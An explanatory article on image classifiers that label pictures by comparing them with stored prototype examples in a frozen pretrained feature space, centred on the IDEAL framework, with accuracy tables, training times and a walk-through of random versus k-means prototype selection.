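# Image classifiers that decide by similarity to stored examples in a frozen feature space

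## Classifying an image by comparing it with stored examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "ship" or "bird". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of calculations in which no individual training picture can be identified. A smaller group of classifiers stores labelled examples, called prototypes, compares a new image with each one, and gives it the label of the closest. The closest prototype also serves as the explanation for the label. For example, an image is labelled "ship" because the prototype nearest to it is a ship.

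Recent versions of this method measure closeness using a large neural network that someone else has already trained and that stays unchanged. *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023), a preprint by three researchers at Lancaster University, introduced the central framework, IDEAL (Interpretable-by-design DEep learning ALgorithms). The journal Neurocomputing published the revised version, *IDEAL* (2025), in April 2025. The approach takes little computation because it skips most of the usual training, and it gives a picture as the reason for every label. How good that reason is depends on what "close" means, which is itself determined by a neural network.

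### Images as points in a space

A computer stores a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit as 784 brightness values. If two such pictures are compared value by value, shifting a digit slightly to the left can make it seem very different from the original. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that comparison-based methods tend to do badly on raw pixels. Their network first compresses the 784 values into 40 numbers, then compares those.

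A network that turns an image into a list of numbers is called a backbone. The numbers are the image's features, and the full list is its feature vector. Each number serves as a coordinate, so every image is a point in a feature space, which many papers call a "latent space". A good backbone places images of similar things near one another. The individual coordinates usually don't correspond to anything we can name, such as the amount of water in the picture.

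Suppose that a backbone produced only two numbers per image. Two stored ships have the features (1, 5) and (2, 6), a stored bird has (6, 2), and a new image has (2, 4). The straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The new image's distance to the first ship is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The second ship is 2.00 away and the bird about 4.47. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the new image gets the label of its single closest prototype, so it is classified as a ship, and the first stored ship can be shown to explain the decision.

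Real backbones work the same way with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. They acquire their weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by training on a large general collection such as ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. A person with a new task, such as telling dog breeds apart, can then continue the training on dog pictures. This is called finetuning, and it moves the points because it changes the weights. Finetuning on ships and birds would probably push the bird in the example farther from the ships. A frozen backbone keeps its weights unchanged, so every picture has the same coordinates whatever the task, and the classifier has to work with the existing distances.

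An ordinary classifier also begins with features, but it stores no examples. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, write it as a feature extractor f, or backbone, followed by a classifier l. For each class c, l has a learned list of weights w and a constant b, and computes the score w·x + b from the feature vector x. The model predicts the class with the highest score. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, l contains about two million weights. If f stays frozen and only l is trained, the result is a linear probe, the natural baseline for a frozen prototype classifier. Its weights summarize what was useful during training, but they don't correspond to any picture a person could inspect.

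### Explanations after the fact and explanations by design

There are two broad ways to explain an image classifier's decisions. One is to train the network first and analyse it afterwards, which researchers call post hoc explanation. The best-known product is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to mark the pixels that most influenced the label. The other is to build a classifier whose computation a person can follow. Researchers call such models interpretable by design, inherently interpretable or "ante hoc"; Wang and colleagues write "ad-hoc" for much the same property.

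The case for the second way comes mostly from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a post hoc explanation as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does, and argues that these explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be equivalent to it and nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

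Even if an explanation model gave the same answers as the original model, it could misdescribe how that model works, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such programs mostly use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation model could therefore match the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the program never used race. A judge who read that explanation would wrongly believe that the program uses race.

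For images, the more common problem is that the explanation leaves too much out. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two heat maps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which pixels are relevant but not why those pixels should favour a dog over a musical instrument. Rudin adds that papers usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers never see the problem.

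A partial description of a model can be true, so the argument that explanations must be wrong goes a little too far. Rudin partly concedes this by proposing to rename many post hoc explanations "summaries of predictions". But someone still has to check, case by case, whether a separate explanation matches the model, which is unnecessary when the model computes its answer from the explanation. Li, Liu and colleagues, including Rudin, had similarly complained that one can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same classification, none of which is the actual reason for it.

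Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, calling this trade-off a myth. The support is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or the maintenance history of New York's electrical grid. On a fixed version of the grid data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Rudin is more cautious about images. Interpretability has no settled definition for them, and the main example, a prototype network from Rudin's own group, was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. Whether comparison reduces an image classifier's accuracy therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer varies with the backbone and with how the prototypes are chosen.

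A classifier that adds prototypes to a frozen backbone is hard to place in this scheme. *ProtoQuant* (2026), a prototype method for frozen backbones, describes post hoc methods as those that add an explainer to an already trained backbone, which on a loose reading would include IDEAL. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of medical images from the digestive tract, discusses "interpretable-by-design approaches over trained foundation features" under the heading of post hoc prototype interpretability. More important than the label is that IDEAL cannot make predictions without its prototypes, whereas removing a saliency map leaves a network's predictions unchanged. In that sense IDEAL meets Rudin's demand, but only for the step from features to label. Why the backbone puts two images close together remains as obscure as in any other network. In *IDEAL*, Angelov, Kangin and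 Zhang acknowledge that prototype methods often still rely on similarity measures that nobody can interpret, and they treat this as a separate open problem.

### From nearest neighbours to frozen backbones

Classifying by comparison is much older than deep learning. The k-nearest-neighbours method keeps every training example and lets the k closest ones vote on the label. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) treats it as prototype learning with no limit on the number of prototypes. The method takes up storage and time. On ImageNet, as Wang and colleagues note, it means keeping all 1.2 million images and searching them for each query, and the neighbours it finds may be atypical of their class. The nearest-centroid method keeps only one point per class, the average of its members. This takes little storage, but the average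 is not useful when the members of a class look very different from each other. Case-based reasoning, a related tradition in artificial intelligence, solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one along with its solution.

Deep networks changed the space in which the comparison takes place. Li, Liu and colleagues built theirs around an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder reconstructs it. Between the two they placed 15 prototypes, points in the 40-number space. Training minimised four quantities at once:

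- the classification error;
- the error in reconstructing the images;
- the distance from each prototype to its nearest training image;
- the distance from each training image to its nearest prototype.

The third term keeps the prototypes near real data, so that the decoder can turn them into recognisable digits, and the fourth gathers the data around the prototypes. The network labelled 99.22% of the test digits correctly. It classified each digit by using a layer of learned weights to combine the distances to all 15 prototypes. This reduces to nearest-prototype classification when each class has one prototype and the weights are fixed at minus one for a class's own prototype and zero for the others.

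Digits are easy to decode, but on photographs the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures, according to *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), whose team overlapped with the earlier one. Their network, ProtoPNet, drops the decoder. Each prototype stands for part of an image, such as the head of a sparrow, and after a round of training the method replaces it with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so users see a piece of a real photograph. The backbone starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, but training adjusts it together with the prototypes, so that patches of each class gather around that class's prototypes and keep away from the others. Getting these explanations therefore requires training the feature space as well.

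*Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* (Angelov and Soares, 2020) describes a classifier that takes 4,096 features per image from a pretrained network, VGG-16, and picks whole training images as prototypes in a single pass over the data, so training requires little computation. On 4,656 frames of road scenes filmed from moving vehicles, the preprint (Angelov and Soares, 2019) reports an accuracy of 99.59% after 4.32 seconds of training, against 99.51% after 836 seconds for VGG-16 itself. The difference in accuracy amounts to about four frames in the whole collection, too few to show much. xDNN trains much faster because it uses a backbone that had already undergone long training.

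Deep Nearest Centroids, by Wang and colleagues, returns to training the backbone, this time from scratch. It removes the final layer of weights and represents each ImageNet class by four cluster centres, each the average of a group of feature vectors. Training alternates between regrouping the images of each class and adjusting the backbone so that each image's feature vector is near a centre of its own class. Because the feature vectors change whenever the weights do, the method updates the centres with a running average.

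With a ResNet-50 backbone, Wang and colleagues' classifier reached 76.49% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.20% for the same network with an ordinary last layer. After training for 90 epochs (passes over the training data) with averages as centres, they replaced each centre with its closest training image and trained for ten more epochs. Accuracy fell only to 76.37%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants explanations that people can look at, but the backbone had ten epochs to adapt to the chosen images. A frozen backbone can't adapt, so it may lose more accuracy.

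By the time of IDEAL, much stronger pretrained backbones were available, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Some had been trained on billions of images. Angelov and colleagues asked how well a classifier could perform if they left such a backbone unchanged and only chose prototypes. They also run their framework with finetuned backbones and compare both versions with a standard finetuned network, so that they can measure how much performance is lost by freezing.

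### The general form

Angelov and colleagues write every classifier of this kind in one formula:

ŷ = h( d(x, p) for all p in P )

Here x is the new image, P is the set of prototypes, and d measures the distance or similarity between x and a prototype p. The function h takes the list of measurements and returns the predicted label ŷ. In the two-number example, P holds two ships and a bird, d produces the list 1.41, 2.00 and 4.47, and h finds the smallest entry and returns the class of that prototype. If h is instead a vote among the nearest few prototypes and P is the entire training set, the formula describes k-nearest neighbours. Both d and h may have parameters to learn, and d's include the backbone's weights.

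The first stage extracts features, and the second selects prototypes and classifies images by comparing them with those prototypes. IDEAL's claim to interpretability applies to the second stage. If the backbone is frozen, d is plain Euclidean distance, and h is winner-takes-all, no free parameters remain to be trained. The only steps left are to pass the training images through the backbone once and choose which points to keep.

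The formula is very general, perhaps too general. An ordinary last layer almost fits it, if one calls each class's weight vector a "prototype" and uses the score w·x + b as the comparison. It doesn't qualify because P must come from the training data, either by selecting representative examples or by clustering. The explanatory value depends on this requirement, since a person can look at the images behind a prototype only if it can be traced to actual images.

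Three earlier methods fit the form as special cases.

| Method | What it compares | Prototypes in P | How h decides | Does the backbone train on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Patches of the image | Learned, then replaced by real training patches | Weighted sum over all prototypes | Yes, jointly with the prototypes |
| xDNN | The whole image | Training images, picked in one pass | Closest prototype | No such step in the original paper; yes according to *IDEAL* |
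| Deep Nearest Centroids | The whole image | Cluster centres within each class, or real images | Closest prototype | Yes, from scratch |
| IDEAL, frozen version | The whole image | Cluster centres or real images | Closest prototype | No |

Two accounts of xDNN conflict, and Angelov is an author of both. *IDEAL* says that xDNN finetunes its backbone on the new task before choosing prototypes, and the 2023 preprint explains that VGG-16 was too weak to do well otherwise. The xDNN preprint describes no finetuning. In its account, the method takes a pretrained VGG-16, standardises the features and then chooses prototypes. The finetuning may have happened without being reported. If it did not happen, xDNN already combined a frozen backbone with stored examples in 2019, and IDEAL's contribution is less the design than the stronger backbones and the systematic comparison of frozen and finetuned versions.

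More recent papers use frozen features for reasons of their own. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) places prototypes directly in the feature space of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, to avoid overfitting on a small wildlife dataset. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* uses frozen features because, when the backbone and the prototypes train together, a good score could come from either. It therefore compares its results only with those of methods that use the same frozen features, not with those of jointly trained prototype networks.

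## What the frozen feature space provides and what freezing costs

To measure what freezing costs, Angelov and colleagues test their framework on five backbones.

### Five backbones and three settings

Three of the backbones are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image: VGG-16 (about 138 million weights), ResNet-50 (25 million) and ResNet-101 (44 million). The other two are vision transformers, ViT-B/16 (86 million) and the larger ViT-L/16. The 16 in the transformers' names means that they read the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

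The transformers also trained on about 3,000 times as many pictures as the convolutional networks. Both groups trained on ImageNet, but the transformers, which come from a project called SWAG, also trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels. Angelov and colleagues credit vision transformers with narrowing the gap between frozen and finetuned models, but the extra data could be just as responsible as the architecture.

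The new tasks come from six collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and STL-10 has ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10. Oxford-IIIT Pet covers breeds of cats and dogs, Caltech-101 covers everyday objects and animals, and EuroSAT consists of satellite images that show how people use the land. The experiments contrast three settings:

- a standard network, finetuned on the new task;
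- prototypes in the frozen feature space;
- prototypes in the feature space of the finetuned network.

The main results use cluster centres as prototypes. The k-means algorithm finds these centres by dividing the images of each class into groups. CIFAR-10 gets 5,000 centres, a tenth of the number of training images, and CIFAR-100 gets 10,000. Angelov and colleagues repeated the prototype experiments five times but finetuned each backbone only once, and they downloaded some of the ResNets already finetuned. Differences of a few tenths of a point between a prototype classifier and a finetuned network therefore mean little.

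### The cost in accuracy

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The linear probe, which also uses frozen features, will matter further on.

| Backbone | Prototypes, frozen | Linear probe, frozen | Prototypes, finetuned | Standard network, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.94 | 83.71 | 92.55 | 92.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.65 | 80.71 | 95.50 | 95.55 |
| ResNet-101 | 91.50 | 84.44 | 95.51 | 95.58 |
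| ViT-B/16 | 95.59 | 96.08 | 98.53 | 98.51 |

In their conclusion, Angelov and colleagues report that freezing lowers the score by 16.61 points for VGG-16 but only 2.94 for ViT-B. They measured both drops against finetuned prototypes, which scored slightly higher than the standard networks.

The contrast looks smaller when measured by error rate. With VGG-16, the frozen version gets 24.06% of the test images wrong and the finetuned version 7.45%. With ViT-B, the error rates are 4.41% and 1.47%. Freezing roughly triples the number of mistakes in both cases, but the stronger backbone starts from a lower error rate, so its frozen version is still right 95.59% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes.

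On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the accuracy gap is large even for the transformer. Frozen prototypes on ViT-B reach 79.12%, against 90.29% for the finetuned network, a gap of 11.17 points. The gap is 14.34 points for ResNet-101, 15.63 for ResNet-50 and 22.53 for VGG-16. Angelov and colleagues describe the gap for vision transformers as "a few percentage points", which fits CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100.

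Replacing the last layer of a finetuned backbone with prototypes has little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100, prototypes in the finetuned ViT-B space reach 90.48%, slightly above the network itself. In the worst case, VGG-16, they lose about 1.4 points. Finetuning packs the images of each class together, so almost any stored example of a class is close to the others.

### Training time

Many users can't or don't want to do the computation that finetuning requires. On a single V100 graphics processor, building the frozen ViT-B classifier for CIFAR-10 took 925 seconds with k-means and 597 seconds with randomly picked prototypes. With finetuning, the same methods took between 15,880 and 16,220 seconds, or about four and a half hours. For CIFAR-100, the methods took 604 to 673 seconds without finetuning and a little over 16,000 seconds with it.

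Picking images at random takes almost no time, so nearly all of the 597 seconds must have gone into running the images through the backbone. Anyone who uses frozen features has to do this once, whichever classifier they use.

Angelov and colleagues report in the preprint that the linear probe on ViT-B took 15,565 seconds, slightly longer than finetuning the entire network, even though the probe has fewer than 8,000 weights to train. They trained it for 25 epochs, and 25 passes of about 600 seconds each come to 15,000 seconds, so their program probably recomputed every feature in every epoch. Frozen features don't change, so one pass is enough unless the training also crops or flips the pictures at random. *CanViT* (2026), a study of vision models, computes the features from five backbones once, saves them to disk and trains the probes on the saved copies. Trained this way, the ViT-B probe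 would probably have taken little more time than the prototypes. The saving of four hours therefore comes from freezing and has little to do with prototypes.

These times exclude the original training of the backbone. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,440 hours of processor time for training the largest version of the model, which has seven billion weights. Keeping the backbone frozen lets thousands of users share the results of that training.

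### The price of prototypes on the same features

A finetuned network differs from a frozen prototype classifier in two respects at once, its features and its last step. The linear probe differs only in the last step, so it shows what a user gives up by choosing prototypes. For ViT-B the accuracies, in percent, are:

| Images | Prototypes | Linear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.59 | 96.08 | −0.49 |
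| CIFAR-100 | 79.12 | 82.79 | −3.67 |
| EuroSAT | 91.43 (91.30 in the preprint's table) | 95.17 | −3.74 |
| Caltech-101 | 94.46 | 96.26 | −1.80 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 94.07 | 94.41 | −0.34 |
| STL-10 | 99.32 | 98.97 | +0.35 |

The journal version makes this comparison hard to see. Its charts show a bar labelled "ViT" for each of six collections. The bar shows the finetuned network's accuracy for the two CIFAR collections but the linear probe's accuracy for the other four, as the preprint's tables show. A reader who assumes that all six bars show finetuned networks will conclude that freezing reduces accuracy very little on pets, objects and satellite images, but Angelov and colleagues report no finetuned results for these.

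Of the 11.17 points lost on CIFAR-100, 7.50 are lost between the finetuned network and a linear probe, and the other 3.67 between the probe and prototypes. So about two thirds of the loss comes from freezing the features and one third from deciding by similarity. On pets and STL-10, the loss from deciding by similarity is nearly zero. The backbone was trained on ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the frozen space probably already separated most of the relevant classes.

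The probe usually does better because a classifier with one prototype per class is a special case of a linear classifier. The squared distance between an image x and a prototype p is |x|² − 2p·x + |p|². The term |x|² is the same for every prototype, so the closest prototype is the one with the highest value of 2p·x − |p|². This is a linear score w·x + b, with w = 2p and b = −|p|². A probe's weights and biases can take any values, so the best probe fits the training images at least as well as the prototypes do.

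With hundreds of prototypes per class, the boundary between two classes can bend, and prototypes may outperform the probe. On CIFAR-10, the cluster centres used as prototypes beat the probe by 5.94 points with ResNet-50 and 7.06 points with ResNet-101, and the margins on CIFAR-100 were about as large. With VGG-16, the probe beat the cluster centres by 7.77 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.19 points on CIFAR-100.

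Prototypes may match the probes on ResNet features because the probes were poor, not because the features suit prototypes particularly well. With ResNet-50, using 5,000 randomly picked training images as prototypes gave 80.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the probe. Angelov and colleagues used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all their probes. Siméoni and colleagues tried 15 learning rates on their larger collections and used a more exact fitting procedure on the smaller ones. If better training would have improved the ViT-B probe too, the table above understates how much accuracy prototypes lose.

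### Transfer from one task to another

Finetuning also has a drawback, because it can make the backbone less accurate on other tasks. Angelov and colleagues finetuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10, froze it, and built prototypes for CIFAR-100 in the new feature space. Compared with the original feature space, accuracy fell from 79.12% to 73.49% with k-means prototypes, from 72.39% to 63.86% with random selection, and from 76.24% to 64.55% with xDNN.

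CIFAR-100 has separate classes for roses, tulips and three other flowers, while CIFAR-10 has no plants. Finetuning on CIFAR-10 trains the network to separate classes such as ships and birds, but nothing in that training prevents the features of roses and tulips from becoming more similar. If the network loses the distinction between them, freezing the backbone again does not restore it.

Angelov and colleagues call this overfitting, which is a little misleading. Overfitting usually means that a model does worse on new images from the same task, whereas the finetuned backbone has specialised in CIFAR-10 and does better on new images from it. The result is no argument against finetuning for a user with one fixed task, since a ViT-B finetuned on CIFAR-100 itself reaches 90.29%. It matters when one feature space has to serve several tasks, or when new classes will arrive later. The test used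 only one finetuned backbone and one pair of rather similar datasets, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other cases.

### Images unlike those the backbone learned from

EuroSAT was among the collections where prototypes fell furthest behind the probe. It is also the only one of the six where the larger ViT-L does worse than ViT-B with k-means prototypes, scoring 88.93% against 91.30%. On the other five, ViT-L does better by 0.39 to 3.06 points. Evidently, a backbone that is better at recognising objects in photographs is not always better at distinguishing crops from pasture in images taken from above.

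Siméoni and colleagues point out that satellite images differ from web photographs in object texture, sensor noise and viewpoint. Medical images differ even more, and the evidence for a diagnosis may occupy a very small part of the picture. This is a particular problem for a classifier that uses plain Euclidean distance, because it gives every coordinate the same weight.

Suppose a backbone turns each X-ray into 100 numbers. One of them differs by 1 between patients with and without a small lesion. Each of the other 99 differs by 0.5 between any two patients, because of their build, posture or the machine. Two patients with the same diagnosis are then √(99 × 0.25), or about 4.97, apart, and two with different diagnoses are about 5.07 apart. The lesion barely affects which prototype is closest, even though the backbone encodes it clearly. A linear probe can set the weights on the 99 irrelevant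 numbers to zero, and finetuning can shrink those numbers. With frozen features and a fixed distance, the only remedy is to choose different prototypes.

### What newer backbones change

The backbones in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Siméoni and colleagues have since trained DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion web images. With its weights frozen and only a linear classifier on top, the largest version scores 99.6% on CIFAR-10, 96.0% on CIFAR-100 and 97.0% on Oxford-IIIT Pet. Both CIFAR scores are higher than those Angelov's team obtained by finetuning all of ViT-B. The comparison is uneven because this version of DINOv3 has about 80 times as many weights as ViT-B, but it suggests that on ordinary photographs a user can now freeze the backbone and still do better than finetuning would have done a few years ago.

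Satellite images have also become less of an obstacle. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second version of DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images and compared it with the original web-trained model on GEO-Bench, a set of satellite tasks that includes its own variant of EuroSAT. On that variant, the frozen web model scored 97.0% and the satellite model 94.8%. The satellite model did better at identifying the causes of deforestation (62.3% against 57.9%) and at estimating tree height. Whether a general backbone suits an unusual kind of image therefore depends on the task as well as the image.

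All these classification scores come from trained linear classifiers, which may still outperform prototypes even with better features. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) studies object recognition using frozen features from the giant version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A classifier trained on the labels outperformed prototypes made by averaging images. That classifier was built around a second set of prototypes, derived from scans of the objects, but replacing these with random ones or shuffling them among the classes changed the improvement by no more than 0.5 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from training on the labels.

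Chest X-rays remain difficult for frozen features. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) tested several backbones, none pretrained on medical images, on 816,183 X-rays from seven collections. The frozen features of the seven-billion-weight DINOv3 did worse than fully finetuned networks with 86 to 89 million weights, so for this task finetuning helped more than making the network about 80 times larger.

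Partial adaptation did not close the gap either. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. In every comparison, LoRA had an AUROC 1.3 to 5.1 points lower than full finetuning. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a certain finding than to a random one without it. They also found that finetuned networks gained most from larger input images when the finding was small or depended on a faint boundary, which supports the idea that a general backbone tends to miss fine detail.

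### The case for adapting the backbone

Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images* that prototype classifiers in particular need an adapted backbone. They consider ordinary training unsuitable because it pulls all images of a class towards a single point, while a doctor who wants to see the different forms a disease can take needs several distinct prototypes per class. Their method, ExPIC, therefore trains the backbone to gather the images of each class around several points.

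ExPIC starts with VGG-16 and a set of prototypes chosen by a variant of xDNN. For each training image with features x, it finds the nearest prototype of the correct class, y, and the nearest prototype of any other class, z. It then adjusts the backbone to reduce the following quantity:

(1 − α) · MSE(x, y) + α / (MSE(x, z) + ε)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the coordinates of two points. The first term falls as the image approaches the correct prototype, and the second falls as it moves away from the wrong one. α sets the balance between the two terms, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training begins with the last layer and unfreezes the earlier layers one at a time. After each stage, the method chooses new prototypes because the points have moved.

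On COVID-QU-Ex, a collection of 33,920 chest X-rays, the unadapted classifier reached 73.47% accuracy with 2,659 prototypes, while ExPIC reached 95.01% with 43. On three smaller collections, one of lung scans and two of mammograms, accuracy rose by 11 to 15 points. Having fewer prototypes may matter even more than the gain in accuracy, because a radiologist can look through 43 images in an afternoon but is unlikely to ever look through 2,659.

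The new training formula accounts for only part of this. Vasconcellos and colleagues added the components one by one on the lung scans, with 209 test images:

| Version | Accuracy | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, features from the last layers | 77.99% | 109 |
| Frozen, features from an earlier layer | 82.78% | 110 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 89.95% | 102 |
| Finetuning with the new formula | 91.39% | 65 |
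| The same, with fewer coordinates per image | 92.82% | 18 |

Reading the features at an earlier layer adds almost five points of accuracy and requires no finetuning. Ordinary finetuning adds another seven. The new formula then adds 1.44 points, or three test images, but its main contribution is to reduce the number of prototypes.

VGG-16 is also the backbone that suffered most from freezing on CIFAR-10, so a gain of this size is little evidence of what a modern backbone would need. The chest X-ray study, where even DINOv3 fell short, is stronger evidence for adaptation in medicine. But neither study rules out that some of the improvement comes from a shortcut. Vasconcellos and colleagues themselves warn that networks trained on COVID-19 X-rays can learn to recognise the hospital or archive an image came from. COVID-QU-Ex combines images from several repositories, so a backbone adapted to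 it could learn that shortcut along with the disease.

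## Choosing prototypes from the whole training set: random selection and k-means

Random selection and k-means are the simplest ways to choose prototypes using the whole training set at once. Angelov and colleagues use them for their main results, and also test xDNN and ELM, which go through the data only once.

### The ideal choice

Ideally, a user would store the images that lead to the fewest errors. If there is room for m prototypes, the task is to choose the m training images that minimize the number of training images whose closest prototype belongs to the wrong class. Without the limit m, the user could store every training image. Each image would then be its own closest prototype, at distance zero, so the training error would be zero even if the classifier did badly on new images.

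Trying every set of prototypes is impractical, because there are about 10^365 ways to pick 120 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A method that always solves the problem quickly probably doesn't exist either, because the problem is NP-hard, which means that such a method could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. Angelov and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-hard by equating it with best-subset selection, the statistical task of finding the few variables that best predict an outcome.

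The consistent subset problem, which dates from 1968, is more closely related. The task is to find the smallest subset of labelled points such that each remaining point has the same label as its nearest point in the subset. Biniaz, Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimum Consistent Subset Problem*, report that this is NP-complete even for points in a plane with only two labels. Finding the best m prototypes is at least as hard, because a method that did so could also solve this problem by trying m = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the training error reached zero.

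Biniaz and colleagues' algorithm needs roughly n^√k steps for n points and a subset of size k, ignoring a constant in the exponent. With 50,000 points and a subset of 100, that is about 10^47 steps. It also works only in two dimensions, whereas ViT-B gives each image 768 coordinates. According to *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* (2023), such results are why much recent research is on approximate methods.

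K-means clustering tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between each image and the closest centre of its own class, rather than the number of classification errors. The hope is that an image near a prototype of its own class will seldom be even nearer to a prototype of another class. Finding the best centres is NP-hard too, but the usual procedure reaches a decent solution within minutes.

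### The two methods step by step

Random selection draws the same number or percentage of images from each class and stores their features with the class label. The usual 5,000 prototypes for CIFAR-10 are 500 per class, or 10% of the training images, and Angelov and colleagues also try 12 per class. They describe using 10% for CIFAR-100 too, but the 10,000 prototypes in their tables are 20% of its training images.

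K-means also treats each class separately:

1. Pick some starting centres, for example a few random images of the class.
2. Assign every image of the class to its closest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the images assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no image changes group.

Suppose a backbone gives two numbers per image and the training set contains six images of ships. Three show sailing boats, at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 3), and three show container ships, at (8, 8), (9, 8) and (10, 5). The classifier may store two ship prototypes. It also has one bird prototype, at (8, 1).

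Random selection can draw 15 pairs of ships, and six of these contain only one kind, so the chance of missing a kind is 40%. Suppose it draws the sailing boats at (1, 2) and (4, 3).

K-means can start from the same unlucky pair. In the first round, the two sailing boats on the left are assigned to the centre at (1, 2), and the other four ships to the centre at (4, 3). Each centre then moves to the average of its group, giving (1, 1.5) and (7.75, 6). The sailing boat at (4, 3) is now 3.35 from the first centre and 4.80 from the second, so it changes group. The new averages are (2, 2) and (9, 7), and no ship changes group after that. K-means has separated the sailing boats from the container ships without labels for the two kinds.

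A user who wants to look at the prototypes can replace each centre with the nearest real image, here (1, 2) and (9, 8). Now a new container ship arrives at (10, 4):

| Ship prototypes | Distance to the closest ship prototype | Distance to the bird | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images: (1, 2) and (4, 3) | 6.08 | 3.61 | Bird |
| K-means centres: (2, 2) and (9, 7) | 3.16 | 3.61 | Ship |
| Nearest real images: (1, 2) and (9, 8) | 4.12 | 3.61 | Bird |

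Random selection fails because it stored no container ship. The nearest real image is a container ship, but it fails because it lies a little farther from the new image than its group's average does. Both kinds of error also occur with real backbones.

### Random images compared with centres

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with frozen backbones, in percent.

| Backbone | Prototypes | Random images | K-means centres | Difference |
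|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 120 | 50.13 | 74.48 | 24.35 |
| VGG-16 | 5,000 | 65.06 | 75.94 | 10.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 120 | 65.55 | 84.12 | 18.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 80.40 | 86.65 | 6.25 |
| ResNet-101 | 120 | 78.08 | 90.19 | 12.11 |
| ResNet-101 | 5,000 | 87.66 | 91.50 | 3.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5,000 | 93.23 | 95.59 | 2.36 |

K-means always does better than random selection, but its advantage shrinks as the backbone improves and the number of prototypes grows. If a certain kind of ship makes up 5% of its class, 12 random draws from that class miss it about 54% of the time, while 500 draws almost never do. With 120 prototypes, random selection's accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.4 points, compared with less than 0.2 for k-means.

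With ViT-B, k-means centres beat random images by only 2.36 points on CIFAR-10, which is an easy dataset for that backbone. In the journal version, their advantage with ViT-B is 0.77 points on STL-10, 3.24 on pets, 5.04 on Caltech-101, 6.73 on CIFAR-100 and 8.67 on EuroSAT. A good backbone therefore reduces the need for careful selection only where it already separates the classes well.

Missing some kinds of image can't fully explain why random selection does worse than k-means. On CIFAR-10, 120 k-means centres outperform 5,000 random images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, even though the 5,000 images must cover nearly every kind. On CIFAR-100, 1,200 centres outperform 10,000 random images with the same three backbones.

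The likely reason is that averaging reduces the influence of incidental details. A photograph's features depend partly on its background, lighting and angle, which can put it closer to a new image, or farther away, regardless of whether the two show the same kind of object. With 12 centres per class on CIFAR-10, each centre is the average of about 417 images, so most of these effects cancel out.

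K-means takes more time than a random draw. With VGG-16, finding 5,000 centres raised the total time from 95 to 2,362 seconds, so the clustering took far longer than running the backbone. With 120 centres the total was 346 seconds, and accuracy was only 1.46 points lower.

### Centres compared with real images

An average of feature vectors usually matches no real image, and a backbone offers no way to turn it back into a picture. Angelov and colleagues therefore also test the nearest real images, which they call "k-means (nearest)". With ViT-L the accuracies, in percent, are:

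| Images | Cluster centres | Nearest real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.48 | 95.62 | −0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.18 | 78.75 | −3.43 |
| STL-10 | 99.71 | 99.56 | −0.15 |
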